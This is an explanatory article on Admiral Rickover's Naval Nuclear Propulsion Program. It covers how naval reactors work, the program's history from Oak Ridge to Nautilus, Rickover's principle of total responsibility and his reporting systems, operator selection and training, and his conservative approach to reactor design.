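# Admiral Rickover's Naval Reactors Program: How It Worked, What Its Safety Record Shows and Whether It Can Be Copied

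## What Naval Reactors is and how it began

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for the nuclear reactors that drive the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. It oversees each reactor from research and design through construction, crew training and decades of operation to the disposal of the spent fuel and the empty reactor compartment. Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer who rose to full admiral, founded the office in the late 1940s and ran it until 1982. The whole enterprise, including its laboratories, shipyards and schools, is officially called the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, or "the program" for short. Congress and other agencies have often asked its staff for advice, most notably after the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia.

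### How a reactor drives a ship

A naval reactor supplies heat to a steam plant. Its core holds uranium fuel. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split, or fission, releasing heat and more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. A reactor is "critical" when this chain reaction just sustains itself, as it does in normal operation. Control rods, made of a material that absorbs neutrons, slow the reaction when they go into the core and let it speed up when they come out.

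In its public handbook the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) describes how the heat becomes motion:

1. Pumps drive water through the core, where it picks up heat. The water is under enough pressure to stay liquid, which is why engineers call this type a pressurized water reactor.
2. The hot water flows through steam generators, passes its heat across a watertight boundary to a second body of water, and returns to the core.
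3. The second body of water is at much lower pressure, so it boils. The steam spins the turbines that turn the propeller and others that make the ship's electricity.
4. The steam condenses back into water, and feed pumps return it to the steam generators.

The two bodies of water never mix, so the radioactive material in the first stays on the reactor's side. No step needs air.

Splitting uranium leaves fragments called fission products, many of them intensely radioactive. In normal operation they stay inside the fuel elements. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026) explain in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* that the radioactivity in the cooling water comes mainly from tiny amounts of metal that wear off the pipes and become radioactive in the core, above all as cobalt-60. A leak of cooling water is therefore far less serious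 than core damage, in which the fuel overheats or breaks until it can no longer hold its fission products. Mueller and colleagues write that fission products could escape from a naval reactor only if the fuel melted and the welded system around it also ruptured.

If something goes wrong, the operators or the automatic protection system can scram the reactor, or shut it down rapidly by inserting the control rods. This stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fission products keep decaying and giving off heat. That heat starts at several percent of the reactor's earlier power and falls over the following hours and days. Without enough cooling to remove it, the core can be damaged hours after a successful scram.

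### Why a submarine is a hard place for a reactor

Earlier submarines were essentially surface ships that could submerge for a while. Their diesel engines needed air, so underwater they relied on batteries that ran down within hours. They then had to surface, or at least raise a snorkel, to recharge. A reactor needs no air, so a nuclear submarine that makes its own oxygen and fresh water from seawater can stay under for about as long as its food lasts.

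The crew of a nuclear submarine lives close to the reactor. Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, was only 320 feet long and 28 feet wide. Two layers of shielding protect the crew, one around the reactor vessel and another around the compartment that contains it, and nobody may enter the compartment until the reactor is shut down. Mueller, Caskey and Bradford (2026) report in *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* that the average nuclear-trained sailor living aboard ship in 2025 received less than three percent of the radiation that the average American got from natural sources that year. This is partly because seawater and a steel hull block much of the natural radiation that people on shore receive.

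The crew also depends on the reactor. Shutting down is usually the safe choice for a reactor, but it can be dangerous for a submerged ship. When a power station on land scrams, its operators can usually draw electricity from the grid to run the cooling pumps, and its customers get their power from elsewhere. A submarine has only a battery and a diesel generator to fall back on, and a scram also takes away its main propulsion, possibly when it is deep and far from help.

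The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says its standards for components are stricter than those for civilian plants because its reactors must withstand battle shock, run quietly, operate close to the crew and change power often and rapidly. A power station can run for months at a steady output, while a warship's captain may want full speed now and near silence a few minutes later. Sailors operate the reactor, with no scientists or design engineers aboard to consult.

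Naval reactors also operate near cities. A utility can choose a permanent site with few neighbors for its power station, but a ship's reactor goes wherever the ship goes. American nuclear-powered ships call at more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and one aircraft carrier has its home port at Yokosuka in Japan. A serious release of radioactive material in any such harbor would expose a large population and could lead other ports to turn the Navy's ships away, as the program's leaders understood from the start.

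The naval setting also has some advantages. Naval reactors are small and relatively simple, and the ocean is an enormous supply of cooling water. Mueller and colleagues note that if seawater floods a reactor, it helps to cool the fuel.

### From Oak Ridge to Nautilus

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, to take over from the wartime Manhattan Project and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. The Navy could still build submarines, but it could not develop a reactor for one without the commission.

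Rickover was then a captain in the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's vessels. He had come to New York at six, when his family fled pogroms in Poland, and had graduated from the Naval Academy in 1922. Williams (2026) writes in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that Rickover was known for organizing large technical programs and had a keen eye for talent. Williams, who heads the Energy Department agency that now houses the program, counts Rickover among his personal heroes but also writes that much of the Navy and the defense industry despised him.

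In 1946 the Navy sent Rickover and a small group of officers and civilians to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology. Physicists understood the theory of nuclear power, but nobody had built a plant that could move a ship. The materials, the components and the methods for making them did not exist, and the plant would have to fit inside a submarine's hull.

Rickover came back to Washington convinced that nuclear propulsion was feasible and kept arguing for it. On August 4, 1948, the Navy created a Nuclear Power Branch in the Bureau of Ships and put him in charge. Early in 1949 he also took a post in the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor division, which let him direct the project from within both the Navy and the commission. Westinghouse worked on a pressurized water reactor at the new Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh. General Electric worked on a reactor cooled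 by liquid sodium at the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York. The Navy tried the sodium-cooled design in one submarine and then gave it up.

In August 1949 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, set January 1955 as the date for a submarine plant to be ready for sea. Rickover's group decided to build a prototype on land first. A prototype is a full working propulsion reactor used to test a design and train crews. Westinghouse built the first one at the commission's test station in Idaho between 1950 and 1953. It stood inside a submarine hull, surrounded by a tank of 300,000 gallons of water to simulate the ocean.

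Work on the ship and the prototype overlapped. Electric Boat, the shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, began building Nautilus in August 1951, and President Truman laid the keel in June 1952, nine months before anyone knew whether the prototype would run. The prototype first reached criticality on March 30, 1953. On June 25 it reached full power, and its operators held it there for 96 hours, long enough to simulate a submerged crossing of the Atlantic.

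The Navy commissioned Nautilus in September 1954. On January 17, 1955, within the target month set more than five years earlier, Commander Eugene Wilkinson took the ship to sea and signaled "Underway on nuclear power." On an early voyage, Nautilus traveled 1,300 miles submerged from Connecticut to Puerto Rico in 84 hours. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, that was ten times farther than any submarine had traveled underwater before.

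The Idaho prototype ran until 1989, and more than 13,000 operators trained on it. In his *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), the program's current director told a Senate subcommittee that the Energy Department had removed the entire plant and returned the land.

### The program today

Houston became director in January 2024. He is the eighth person to hold the job, and he answers to both the Navy and the Energy Department. The program's working parts are spread across the country, and most of the people in them are employees of contractors or shipyards:

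- Headquarters, in Washington, has a small staff of engineers who make all the major technical decisions, from design and purchasing to maintenance and training.
- Two laboratories, Bettis and Knolls, do the research and engineering, with nearly 8,000 staff between them. The government owns them and a contractor, at present Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates them. The same contractor runs a facility in Idaho that examines spent fuel, and the Kesselring Site in New York State, where the one prototype still in operation stands.
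- A separate contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the main reactor plant components from private manufacturers. The heavy ones take four to eight years to make.
- Six shipyards, with about 70,000 employees, build and service the ships. Two are private companies, Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding, and these build every new nuclear vessel. The Navy owns the other four, which do overhauls, refueling and repairs.
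- The schools are in Charleston, South Carolina. Students learn the theory there and then qualify on a live reactor, either at the New York prototype or aboard a moored training ship, a retired submarine that stays at the pier.

*Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) describes all this as a joint program controlled by a single headquarters. It dates the first radioactive work for the program at Bettis and Knolls to 1950, so two of the program's main institutions are almost as old as the program itself. Houston told the senators that many of the key structures are due for replacement.

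At the end of 2025 the Navy had 69 nuclear submarines, 12 nuclear aircraft carriers and 3 moored training ships in operation. The latest published reactor count is 97, from December 2024. There are more reactors than ships mainly because each carrier has two. The official ship counts differ slightly. The program's 2025 handbook lists 11 carriers, and it gives 66 submarines on one page and 68 on another. The twelfth carrier is probably the John F. Kennedy, which went through builder's trials early in 2026 and which Houston said in April would soon be delivered.

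The program was much larger in 1979, when Rickover counted 127 ships and 153 reactors. Both numbers have since fallen by more than a third, but reactor cores now last much longer. Nautilus needed new fuel after about 62,000 miles, while a modern core lasts for over a million. The reactor in a Virginia-class attack submarine should run for the ship's planned life of 33 years without refueling.

Engineers count operating experience in reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year. By December 2024 the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years, an average of a little over a hundred reactors in service since 1953. The program states that it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed human health or the environment.

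People who discuss that claim often use the term safety culture, meaning the shared habits and priorities by which an organization gives safety the attention it needs. The term came into general use after a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test in April 1986. That year, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear body, used it in a report on the accident to describe failings in how people at the plant and above it had treated safety. The group published a formal definition in 1991. Rickover had left office in 1982 and died in July 1986, so later writers who credit him with building a safety culture are using a term that was not yet in general use while he ran the program.

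## Who answers for a naval reactor

On May 24, 1979, eight weeks after a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted, Rickover testified to a House subcommittee about how the Navy kept its reactors safe. He declined to judge the accident because the facts were not all in and lawsuits were possible. In his *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he said that nuclear power had called for "a new concept of total responsibility", in which one person had to answer for research, design, construction, crew training, operation and repair.

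Rickover's test of responsibility was whether, after something goes wrong, anyone can point to the one person responsible. He explained the idea mainly by listing arrangements that he thought would fail. These included the Navy having one person in charge of its nuclear plants while the Atomic Energy Commission had another, the commission putting different officials over the naval program and the laboratories that did its work, and five or six admirals each running a piece. Government usually divides work in these ways, and Rickover compared the result to Thomas Nast's cartoon in which each member of the Tweed Ring, the corrupt circle that ran New York City around 1870, points his thumb at his neighbor.

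When a pump fails at sea, the designer can blame the crew, the crew can blame the shipyard, and the shipyard can blame the drawings. Under total responsibility they may still argue, but they all answer to a director who has to get the pump fixed, whoever is right.

The director's responsibility did not relieve anyone below him of their own. Rickover said a ship's commanding officer had the greatest overall responsibility for operating its reactor safely. At the prototypes, a trainee qualified only when the contractor's plant manager was willing to answer for the plant's safety with that trainee on watch. The fleet's commanders, not Rickover, decided where the ships went and what they did there.

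### One official in two agencies

The law gave reactor development to the commission, so a naval officer who wanted to change a reactor would normally have had to write to the commission's staff, who had their own budget and priorities. A disagreement could then have moved up through both organizations for months. Rickover held posts in both, so he could settle it himself. According to an often-repeated story, he would send the commission a formal request as a naval officer and then answer it as a commission official.

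The Department of Energy and the Navy had competing needs for the prototype reactors. By 1979 the department had inherited them from the Atomic Energy Commission and owned them mainly for testing equipment. The Navy supplied most of the operating crews and needed the same reactors for training. Special testing could take time away from training, so each plant ran on a nine-month schedule that set when it would operate and when it would shut down for maintenance or tests. Rickover ran both the testing and training programs.

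Holding posts in both agencies also let him use one agency's rules to support the other's. A Navy instruction reserved the key watches in a ship's propulsion plant for graduates of his one-year course, and half of that course took place on the Energy Department's reactors under the department's supervision.

A person who reports to two agencies is also harder to supervise, since he can answer an unwelcome order from one with an objection from the other. For most of Rickover's time in charge, the arrangement depended on agreements between the agencies and on his standing. A 1982 presidential order, which Congress later wrote into law, made it permanent.

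### How the news reached him

One person can answer for 153 reactors only if he knows what is happening to them. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints an article that Rickover wrote in September 1979 for a new magazine for federal managers. In it, he dismissed "management information systems" as gimmicks. He wanted regular reports from key people, in plain English, on the problems they had found, what they were doing about them and what help they needed from him.

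Every commanding officer of a nuclear ship wrote to Rickover periodically about problems in the propulsion plant. Each letter also listed the training the captain had held since the last one: the subject, the date, who attended, who monitored it and the crew's grades. If Rickover or his staff thought the training was inadequate, they called the captain or sometimes the captain's boss.

A captain or prototype manager had to send a written incident report directly to Rickover about any equipment malfunction, operating difficulty or departure from procedure. Rickover told the subcommittee that he read every one. His staff also read them, looking for problems common to several plants. Rickover said that full investigations of seemingly trivial failures had many times led to changes that prevented something worse.

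At the prototype reactors, Rickover's field staff, certain contractor managers, the senior naval officer and a separate group of evaluators with sea experience all wrote to him every week. He also required his field representatives to carry out what he called monitor watches, in which someone who knew the work observed it, often at night. These lasted at least two hours, because by then the crew would have stopped performing for the visitor.

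Because so many people wrote to Rickover, a manager who left a problem out of his letter risked having someone else report it. The people Rickover watched did not always like this. A submarine officer who had helped Rickover since the 1940s writes in the foreword to Duncan's official history, *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990), that people in shipyards and factories called the representatives "Rickover's spies".

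Rickover checked on his own headquarters by reading copies of his staff's outgoing letters every day. People in the program called these copies "pinks" after the color of the paper. He learned from them what his engineers were approving and promising in his name, often early enough to stop it.

### From a defect to a new procedure

To see how these pieces work together, suppose a valve in a submarine's reactor plant sticks half open when the crew tries to shut it.

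1. The crew makes the plant safe, using the emergency procedure on board. The commanding officer then writes to Rickover to explain what happened, why, and what the crew has done to prevent a repeat. He files the Navy's ordinary reports separately.
2. Rickover reads the report. The headquarters engineers who look after that equipment study it and check whether other ships have had the same trouble.
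3. Engineers at Bettis or Knolls work out the cause and propose a remedy, perhaps a different order of steps for closing the valve.
4. The responsible headquarters engineer decides whether to accept it and signs the letter that changes the procedure, provided he has earned the authority to sign. Rickover sees the copy and can reverse the decision. A costly or disputed change goes to him first.
5. Every ship with that type of plant gets the revised procedure, and so does any prototype that needs it. An article in a technical bulletin tells other crews about it, and the schools change their lessons if necessary.

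The captain can make repairs, but he cannot change the procedure on his own. Rickover demanded strict compliance with the procedure as written, so an error in it would have reached every ship that used it. This made the reports from sea more important.

In one case, Rickover learned that electronics technicians lacked the skills to maintain the equipment that went with the reactor plant, so he ordered a five-week course at the prototype sites in Idaho and New York.

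### Starting the reactor and going to sea

Rickover kept some decisions for himself. Four to six weeks before a ship's new core first went critical, a team of at least four from his staff spent several days questioning the crew, watching drills and inspecting the plant. The team's leader recommended a pass or a fail, and Rickover personally approved the result. Just before startup, the shipyard's commander or the Navy's supervisor of shipbuilding asked permission by naval message, and Rickover gave it himself.

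Rickover then went to sea with the ship. Hicks (2013) writes in *Letters From Sea* that there were about 130 initial sea trials and that Rickover made it a rule to be aboard for every one unless he was in the hospital. Typically, more than half of a new ship's crew had never been to sea, although two-thirds of its nuclear-trained members had to have served on another nuclear ship. Rickover made the crew work the ship and its propulsion plant to the limit without outside advisers.

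By being aboard for the trials, he shared the risk of whatever he had approved, and the builders knew in advance that he would. It is hard to say how much this improved the ships. A trial can expose bad workmanship or a poorly trained crew, but it cannot show how a valve will behave after fifteen years of use, so he depended on the reports for that.

The trips also had a political use. On the way home Rickover sent letters to members of Congress and the executive branch saying that the ship had completed its trials. Hicks helped organize and write these letters in 1977 as executive officer, or second in command, of the submarine Philadelphia. Rickover also sent one to a historian who worked for the *Detroit News*, the *USS Nimitz Sea Trials Letter* (1975), which he wrote in the North Atlantic on March 3.

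### Facing the facts

Rickover told the subcommittee that people tend to hope things will work out even when the evidence suggests otherwise. He thought the temptation was worst for someone who had put years into a project and felt it was his. The person in charge had to stop and make the change, whatever the effect on cost and schedule, and let his subordinates see him do it so that they would do the same. In the article Yang reprints, Rickover wrote that a manager must, figuratively, "kill his own child" if necessary, because the manager is only a trustee for the government.

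The best-known case came in September 1954, about two weeks before the Navy commissioned Nautilus. A small steam pipe burst during tests at the pier. The shipyard had installed ordinary welded pipe where the specification called for seamless pipe, which is stronger. Nobody could be sure where else the yard had made the same mistake, so Rickover had it tear out and replace all the suspect steam piping. The Navy's deadline for having the plant ready for sea was then four months away.

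Much of the pipe that came out may have been good. Rickover held that the yard had to prove that a pipe was right, and it could not. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, he habitually had finished work ripped out on mere suspicion, most often in the early years, before contractors learned what he would do. Total responsibility made such decisions quicker, because the person who would have to explain the delay could also order it. It also meant that few people could have stopped him if he had chosen to take a chance on the pipe.

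### What if the one person is wrong?

Rickover's test for responsibility assigns blame after a failure, but it can also improve decisions beforehand if the person who would be blamed expects it and has the power to act. Rickover did expect it. The foreword's writer thinks he knew that even a small accident would end his career, because so many people wanted an excuse to get rid of him. He also expected to stay in his job. An officer who changes jobs every three years can leave a weak design for his successor, but Rickover was still answering in 1979 for plants he had approved in the 1950s. The first principle in his article is that a person must feel he owns his job and will remain in it indefinitely.

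Naming one person as responsible does little unless that person also has knowledge and power. A director who could not understand an incident report, or could not stop work in a shipyard, would take the blame for failures he could not prevent. Rickover told the subcommittee about an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering trouble. The admiral asked for a copy of one procedure that the program used to find faulty equipment, but it did not solve his problem. Rickover said this was because each part of the program depended on all the others.

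One argument against giving one person the whole job is that Rickover had to deliver ships and also judge whether their reactors were safe. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because critics objected to one agency both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. A defender could answer that Rickover understood exactly what he was giving up when he chose between speed and safety, but that defense holds only as long as his judgment is good.

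Rickover did accept outside checks, and in his article he called independent review of his own work essential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards both reviewed the safety of the Navy's ships, but they only gave advice and did not license the reactors. In 1967 the Chief of Naval Operations set up examining boards in the Atlantic and Pacific fleets, which took over the annual examination of crews from Rickover's staff. By 1979 the boards were conducting more than 180 examinations a year. The examiners did not work for Rickover, but they had all come up through his program.

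These checks were better suited to finding a badly trained crew than a bad decision by the director. According to the foreword to Duncan's history, people who didn't quickly learn that Rickover was the only final authority tended to lose their jobs. An engineer who has seen that happen has good reason to keep quiet when he thinks the director is wrong. The foreword adds that Rickover got rid of each likely successor as soon as one appeared and, in old age, ignored his own decline. Its writer calls himself a devotee of the nuclear submarine from the start and thinks nobody else could have done the job so well, so his criticisms are harder to dismiss as an enemy's complaints.

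### His dependence on Congress

Rickover formally answered to superiors in two agencies. He told the subcommittee that Congress and the civilian atomic agencies had fully supported him for more than thirty years, but that the Navy and the Defense Department had done so less consistently. The congressional support came mainly through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the armed services and appropriations committees.

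By 1953 the Navy had passed Rickover over for promotion to admiral, which meant he would have to retire after thirty years of service. The Senate, which must confirm such promotions, blocked the Navy's whole list of new admirals because he was not on it, until the Secretary of the Navy, Robert Anderson, ordered a special selection board, which chose Rickover. Without the Senate's intervention, the program would have lost its director before Nautilus went to sea.

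The episode shows that Rickover's principle works only if the person in charge has a powerful protector, because someone who stops work, embarrasses contractors and overrides colleagues will make enemies. According to the foreword, Congress was the real source of Rickover's power, and he treated its members with a deference he never showed the Navy or industry. Members also got much of what they knew about naval reactors from him, which limited how well they could check him.

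## Selecting, training and examining the people

A submarine on patrol often keeps radio silence, so its crew may have to deal with a reactor problem without advice from shore. Rickover told the House subcommittee in 1979 that he considered training at least as important as anything else in the program. More than three-quarters of his written statement is about choosing, teaching and checking the operators.

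One young man who applied that year was a college senior studying physics who wanted to become an officer. Another had just finished high school and wanted to operate a reactor as an enlisted sailor.

### Getting in

The first nuclear-trained officers already had experience at sea, but the growing fleet soon needed more officers than that group could supply. From 1960 Rickover also took top students straight from the Naval Academy and other officer programs. By 1979 more than 95 percent of new nuclear officers came directly from the academy or a civilian college, so an officer studying physics in the program might never have been to sea.

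The Navy's personnel bureau checked a candidate's grades, and then he went to Washington for interviews. Steven Krahn, a former Naval Reactors engineer, describes them in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, an undated paper that urges the rest of the Energy Department to borrow the program's methods. Three senior people from different parts of headquarters each interviewed the candidate, mainly about technical subjects. They had his college record but no set list of questions. One might give him a calculus problem and another ask him to explain a principle of thermodynamics. They also asked about world affairs or his hobbies, to see whether he noticed anything outside his studies. They most valued intelligence, common sense and forcefulness.

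Rickover interviewed each candidate last and made the decision. Some candidates found this interview humiliating, and senior naval officers kept asking Rickover to abolish the whole interview procedure. They wanted him to set academic standards, admit everyone who met them and let the course remove the weak. Rickover answered that interviews identified people with good grades who would fail the course, which saved money. He also thought some candidates could pass every examination and still be unfit to take charge of a reactor at sea.

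Enlisted candidates did not have to interview with Rickover. They needed a high-school diploma, a year of algebra with at least a C, and high scores on the military's aptitude tests and a separate test for nuclear candidates. The program also considered character, and frequent traffic violations could keep a candidate out if they suggested recklessness. For both officers and enlisted men, any illegal drug use after joining the Navy meant permanent removal from nuclear duty, however well they performed afterward.

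He then went through basic training and two to five months at an ordinary Navy technical school. If he later failed the nuclear course, he could still work on a conventional ship. Before the course began, he spent three or six weeks reviewing mathematics and physics and learning how to study.

### Six months of theory

Both men now went to Nuclear Power School, then in Orlando, Florida. The course lasted six months and included about 700 hours in the classroom. They studied mathematics, physics, chemistry, materials, radiation, and how heat and fluids move through a plant. The officer's classes went up to graduate level, while the enlisted man's were at undergraduate level.

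An operator needs the theory when something happens that the routine doesn't cover. Krahn explains that if a plant goes outside its normal limits, the crew must know how to bring it back and what damage it may have suffered. In combat, the officers may also need to know how much margin they have left.

Headquarters controlled the teaching through a guide for each subject, which set the topics, their order, the hours for each and the examination dates. The school drafted each guide, the Bettis laboratory reviewed it and headquarters approved it. This made it hard for the school to drop a difficult topic when too many students were failing.

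Students had quizzes every week, a two-hour examination about every ten days and a four-hour final paper. The school used no multiple-choice or true-false questions. Students had to write explanations and definitions or work through calculations, which made it harder to guess. The staff checked each examination in several steps:

1. Two members of the teaching division wrote and reviewed the paper.
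2. A colleague sat it as a trial, to find bad questions and see whether the time was right.
3. The division director, the department head, a scientist whom Bettis had stationed at the school and finally the commanding officer reviewed it. They checked the answers, the difficulty and whether it matched the subject guide.
4. After grading it, the instructor went over the paper with the class and met individually with anyone who had failed.

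The instructors had to pass examinations too. A new instructor spent about three months preparing. In that time he took the course he was going to teach, passed oral examinations and gave a trial lecture to the commanding officer. After that he sat a written examination every year. Each time he taught the subject, someone senior or someone from Bettis watched at least two of his lessons.

Students with below-average grades had to sign in whenever they studied at the school, so that advisers could compare their hours with their results. According to Krahn, a notice at the school warned that "even the smartest have to work as hard as those who struggle to pass." Rickover personally approved each dismissal of an officer student, and a member of his staff approved those of enlisted students.

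### Twenty-six weeks on a working reactor

The students then spent 26 weeks at one of the program's prototypes, of which there were eight in 1979. For the first five weeks they were at the site twelve hours a day, attending lectures and studying. They also went into the plant and traced its pipes and cables by hand. They could not take their homework away because the material was classified.

They then joined crews that ran the plant around the clock. Each student had to learn about 60 systems and spent roughly four hours on each, including an oral test. From about the ninth week he stood training watches, in which he operated the equipment while a qualified operator stood by to stop any mistake. Before the student started a pump, the instructor might ask him what each step in the procedure was for and what would happen if he skipped it.

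A student needed about a thousand instructor signatures to finish. The staff embossed some of them to prevent forgery, but cheating on examinations still became a problem later.

Officers trained as engineering officers of the watch, who run the propulsion plant during a shift, but they also had to learn the enlisted jobs. At one prototype, an officer stood at least 180 hours of training watches, 70 percent of them at stations other than his own. Enlisted men learned the stations and routine maintenance for their specialties.

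To qualify, the officer had to pass a final watch in front of three judges, one each from Rickover's field office, the plant's management and the instructors. They graded him separately, and all three had to pass him. He also took an eight-hour written examination, twice as long as the enlisted version. The last step was an oral examination before a board of four, which usually took two to three hours. He failed if any member gave him a failing grade in any subject. He could try again before more senior examiners, but a third attempt required Rickover's approval. The program probably lost some good operators under these rules, since one harsh examiner could fail a student, but the rules also made it harder for a weak student to pass.

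Once qualified, both men stood watches without an instructor until their class graduated. In 1979, Rickover said that about 12 percent of officers and 20 percent of enlisted students failed academically over the whole year. Krahn, apparently writing in the 1990s, gives a combined rate of roughly 10 percent and also says that officers failed less often than enlisted students.

### Why not use a simulator?

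Rickover refused to train beginners on reactor simulators, although several companies had offered to train his operators faster that way. He told the subcommittee that when a student makes a mistake on a simulator, the instructor puts the switch back and the lesson continues. Rickover thought this taught students to expect no consequences. On a submerged submarine near an enemy, the same mistake could shut down the reactor, and the crew could not surface and start again.

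A more realistic simulator would not meet this objection, because the student would still know that nothing could go wrong. But nobody can deliberately cause a dangerous failure on a working reactor to give students practice. For some emergencies, Rickover's crews received imitation signs of trouble and walked through the response, which was also a kind of simulation.

The program has kept his rule for a student's first qualification, which now takes place at the one remaining prototype or aboard a moored training ship. Krahn says the program wants trainees to face the same plant behavior and risks they will meet at sea. The Navy now also uses engine-room simulators to supplement time on a live reactor, but not to replace it.

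### Qualifying again at sea

When the two men reached their first ship, they had to qualify again on its particular plant. The officer usually needed three to six months. The enlisted man started with a simpler station, so he could be useful quickly, and worked up to reactor operator. The ship's captain had to personally certify every reactor operator.

Qualifications could also lapse. An engineering officer of the watch had to stand at least two four-hour watches a month or his name came off the list of qualified officers. Anyone who went more than six months without standing a particular watch had to requalify completely. Even those who stood watch regularly had to requalify every two years, because Rickover believed that knowledge fades however often a person does the job.

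Crews practiced emergencies constantly, sometimes without warning. The captain approved each drill, and observers met beforehand to agree on how it would start and what the crew should do. During the drill, they immediately corrected any mistake that would teach the wrong response if left uncorrected, and safety observers stopped anything that could endanger the reactor. Afterward, the engineer officer, who headed the ship's engineering department, went over the errors with the crew.

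A junior officer was expected to qualify for the engineer's job before the end of his first or second tour at sea. After at least two years aboard a nuclear ship, he went to Washington for a seven-and-a-half-hour written examination and three oral interviews the next day. If he failed any part, he usually got one more chance and had to retake everything. By 1979 no nuclear-trained officer could become second in command or captain of a nuclear ship without passing.

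An officer chosen to command a ship returned to headquarters for 13 weeks. Senior engineers there taught him about his future ship's plant, from reactor physics to chemistry. He had to pass another long written exam and an oral exam on reactor safety by a board of four. Rickover gave the final approval. The course also let captains and headquarters engineers get to know one another before they had to discuss a problem by telephone.

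Once a year, one of the fleet's examining boards sent a team to each ship. The team's leader had commanded a nuclear ship, and the other three members had been engineer officers. Over two to five days they watched drills, questioned operators and inspected the machinery. They gave the ship a grade and noted whether it had improved since the last visit. The report went to the ship's operational commander, the Chief of Naval Operations and Rickover, who then discussed it with the captain by telephone. A ship with serious weaknesses had to report by a deadline how it had corrected them.

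### Training the engineers at headquarters

The engineers who approved procedures and designs did not operate reactors, so headquarters trained them differently. Krahn writes that Rickover at first hired experienced people from the Navy and the national laboratories. By the 1960s headquarters preferred to train its own engineers. Officers who wanted to join its staff had to be in the top tenth of their class at a well-regarded school.

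New engineers took an introductory course during their first six months. After six to twelve months on the job they went to a reactor engineering school at Bettis, where most of the teachers were working specialists from the laboratory. At the end of the school, each student designed a naval reactor. The design had to meet set performance targets, and the student had to show that the reactor would shut down safely even with one control rod stuck out of the core. The students then spent three weeks on shift work at a prototype and two weeks at a shipyard.

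Back at headquarters, senior engineers questioned the new engineer on his work and on how his decisions would affect the fleet. If he did well, he received signature authority, the right to approve proposals on the program's behalf. This authority had several levels, so an engineer could sign for small matters before larger ones. The first tour lasted two to five years and served as a trial, and those who could not do the work left when it ended.

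A ship's officers could telephone these engineers from anywhere in the world. According to Krahn, one call was usually enough, and headquarters confirmed any approval in writing within 24 hours.

### Is it the training or the people?

The program's operators may be good because of the training, or because the program picks people who would do well anywhere. Krahn thinks selection probably matters most, since no course can make up for choosing the wrong person. He says officers fail less often than enlisted students mainly because of the interviews. But officers also have college degrees and more science education when they arrive, so the difference in failure rates does not show that the interviews work.

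Rickover's critics had proposed that he drop the interviews, which would have been close to a proper test of them. The program would have admitted some people he would have rejected, and their later results would have shown whether he was right about them. He refused, so that evidence does not exist. Research on hiring gives some reason to doubt the interviews' value, because it has generally found that interviews without set questions predict performance less well than structured ones. Rickover also never interviewed the enlisted sailors, who stand most of the watches in a reactor plant.

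Training must account for part of the result, because even a clever, carefully selected graduate has to be taught how a particular valve works and can forget it later. The electronics technicians who needed Rickover's extra five-week course had already passed the program's selection process.

It is much harder to say how much training is enough, or which parts of it matter. The accident record cannot settle this, because the program reports no reactor accidents that could be used to compare well-trained and less well-trained crews. Comparing ships' examination grades with the number of incidents they had afterward would be a better test, but neither Rickover nor Krahn offers such a comparison. Rickover told the subcommittee that his methods had worked and that he would have used a better way if he had known of one, but he did not claim that they were the only way to train operators.

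## Conservative reactor design and the choice of water over sodium

Even a well-trained crew needs time to work out what has gone wrong, and how much time it has depends largely on the plant's design. Rickover called his approach to design "conservative", meaning that it left enough margin to cover effects nobody had foreseen.

In his 1979 testimony, Rickover said the basic design had to include enough margin from the start. If it has too little, engineers try to compensate by adding equipment, such as another alarm or an automatic valve. These additions can also fail, and they make the plant harder to understand, which offsets some of the safety they were supposed to provide.

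The Atomic Energy Commission tested its reactors in the Idaho desert, where distance and engineered safeguards would limit the harm from an accident. A submarine's crew cannot get away from its reactor, so Rickover relied on perfect parts and competent people to prevent accidents, according to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the desert site.

### Rickover's list

Rickover gave the House subcommittee a list of what he considered conservative practice. These were its main points about the reactor plant itself:

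- Use ordinary, very pure water as the coolant, and choose materials that engineers already know from similar work.
- Design for the worst credible set of circumstances instead of average or probable conditions.
- Provide enough duplication that the failure of one component neither shuts down the plant nor damages the reactor.
- Make the plant settle by itself after any disturbance it is likely to meet, so that the operator does not have to act at once.
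- Keep the systems simple and let operators control them directly, with as little automatic control as possible.
- Run a prototype of the same design on land, and put it through those disturbances, before the ship's plant operates.
- Confirm the design with extensive analysis, full-scale models and tests.

A cooling pump illustrates the rule about the worst credible case. Engineers designing for average conditions might choose a pump that copes with typical seawater and clean pipes. Under Rickover's rule, they would assume tropical seawater, fouled pipes and a misleading gauge all at once. The ship would carry a pump whose full capacity it almost never needed.

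This method's weakness is that somebody has to decide which accidents are credible. Civilian designers had concentrated on a few severe ones, above all the sudden break of a large pipe. The Three Mile Island accident resulted from a small valve that stuck open and operators who misread the signs. A statistical study of many small failures, the kind of approach Rickover distrusted, is better at finding such accidents.

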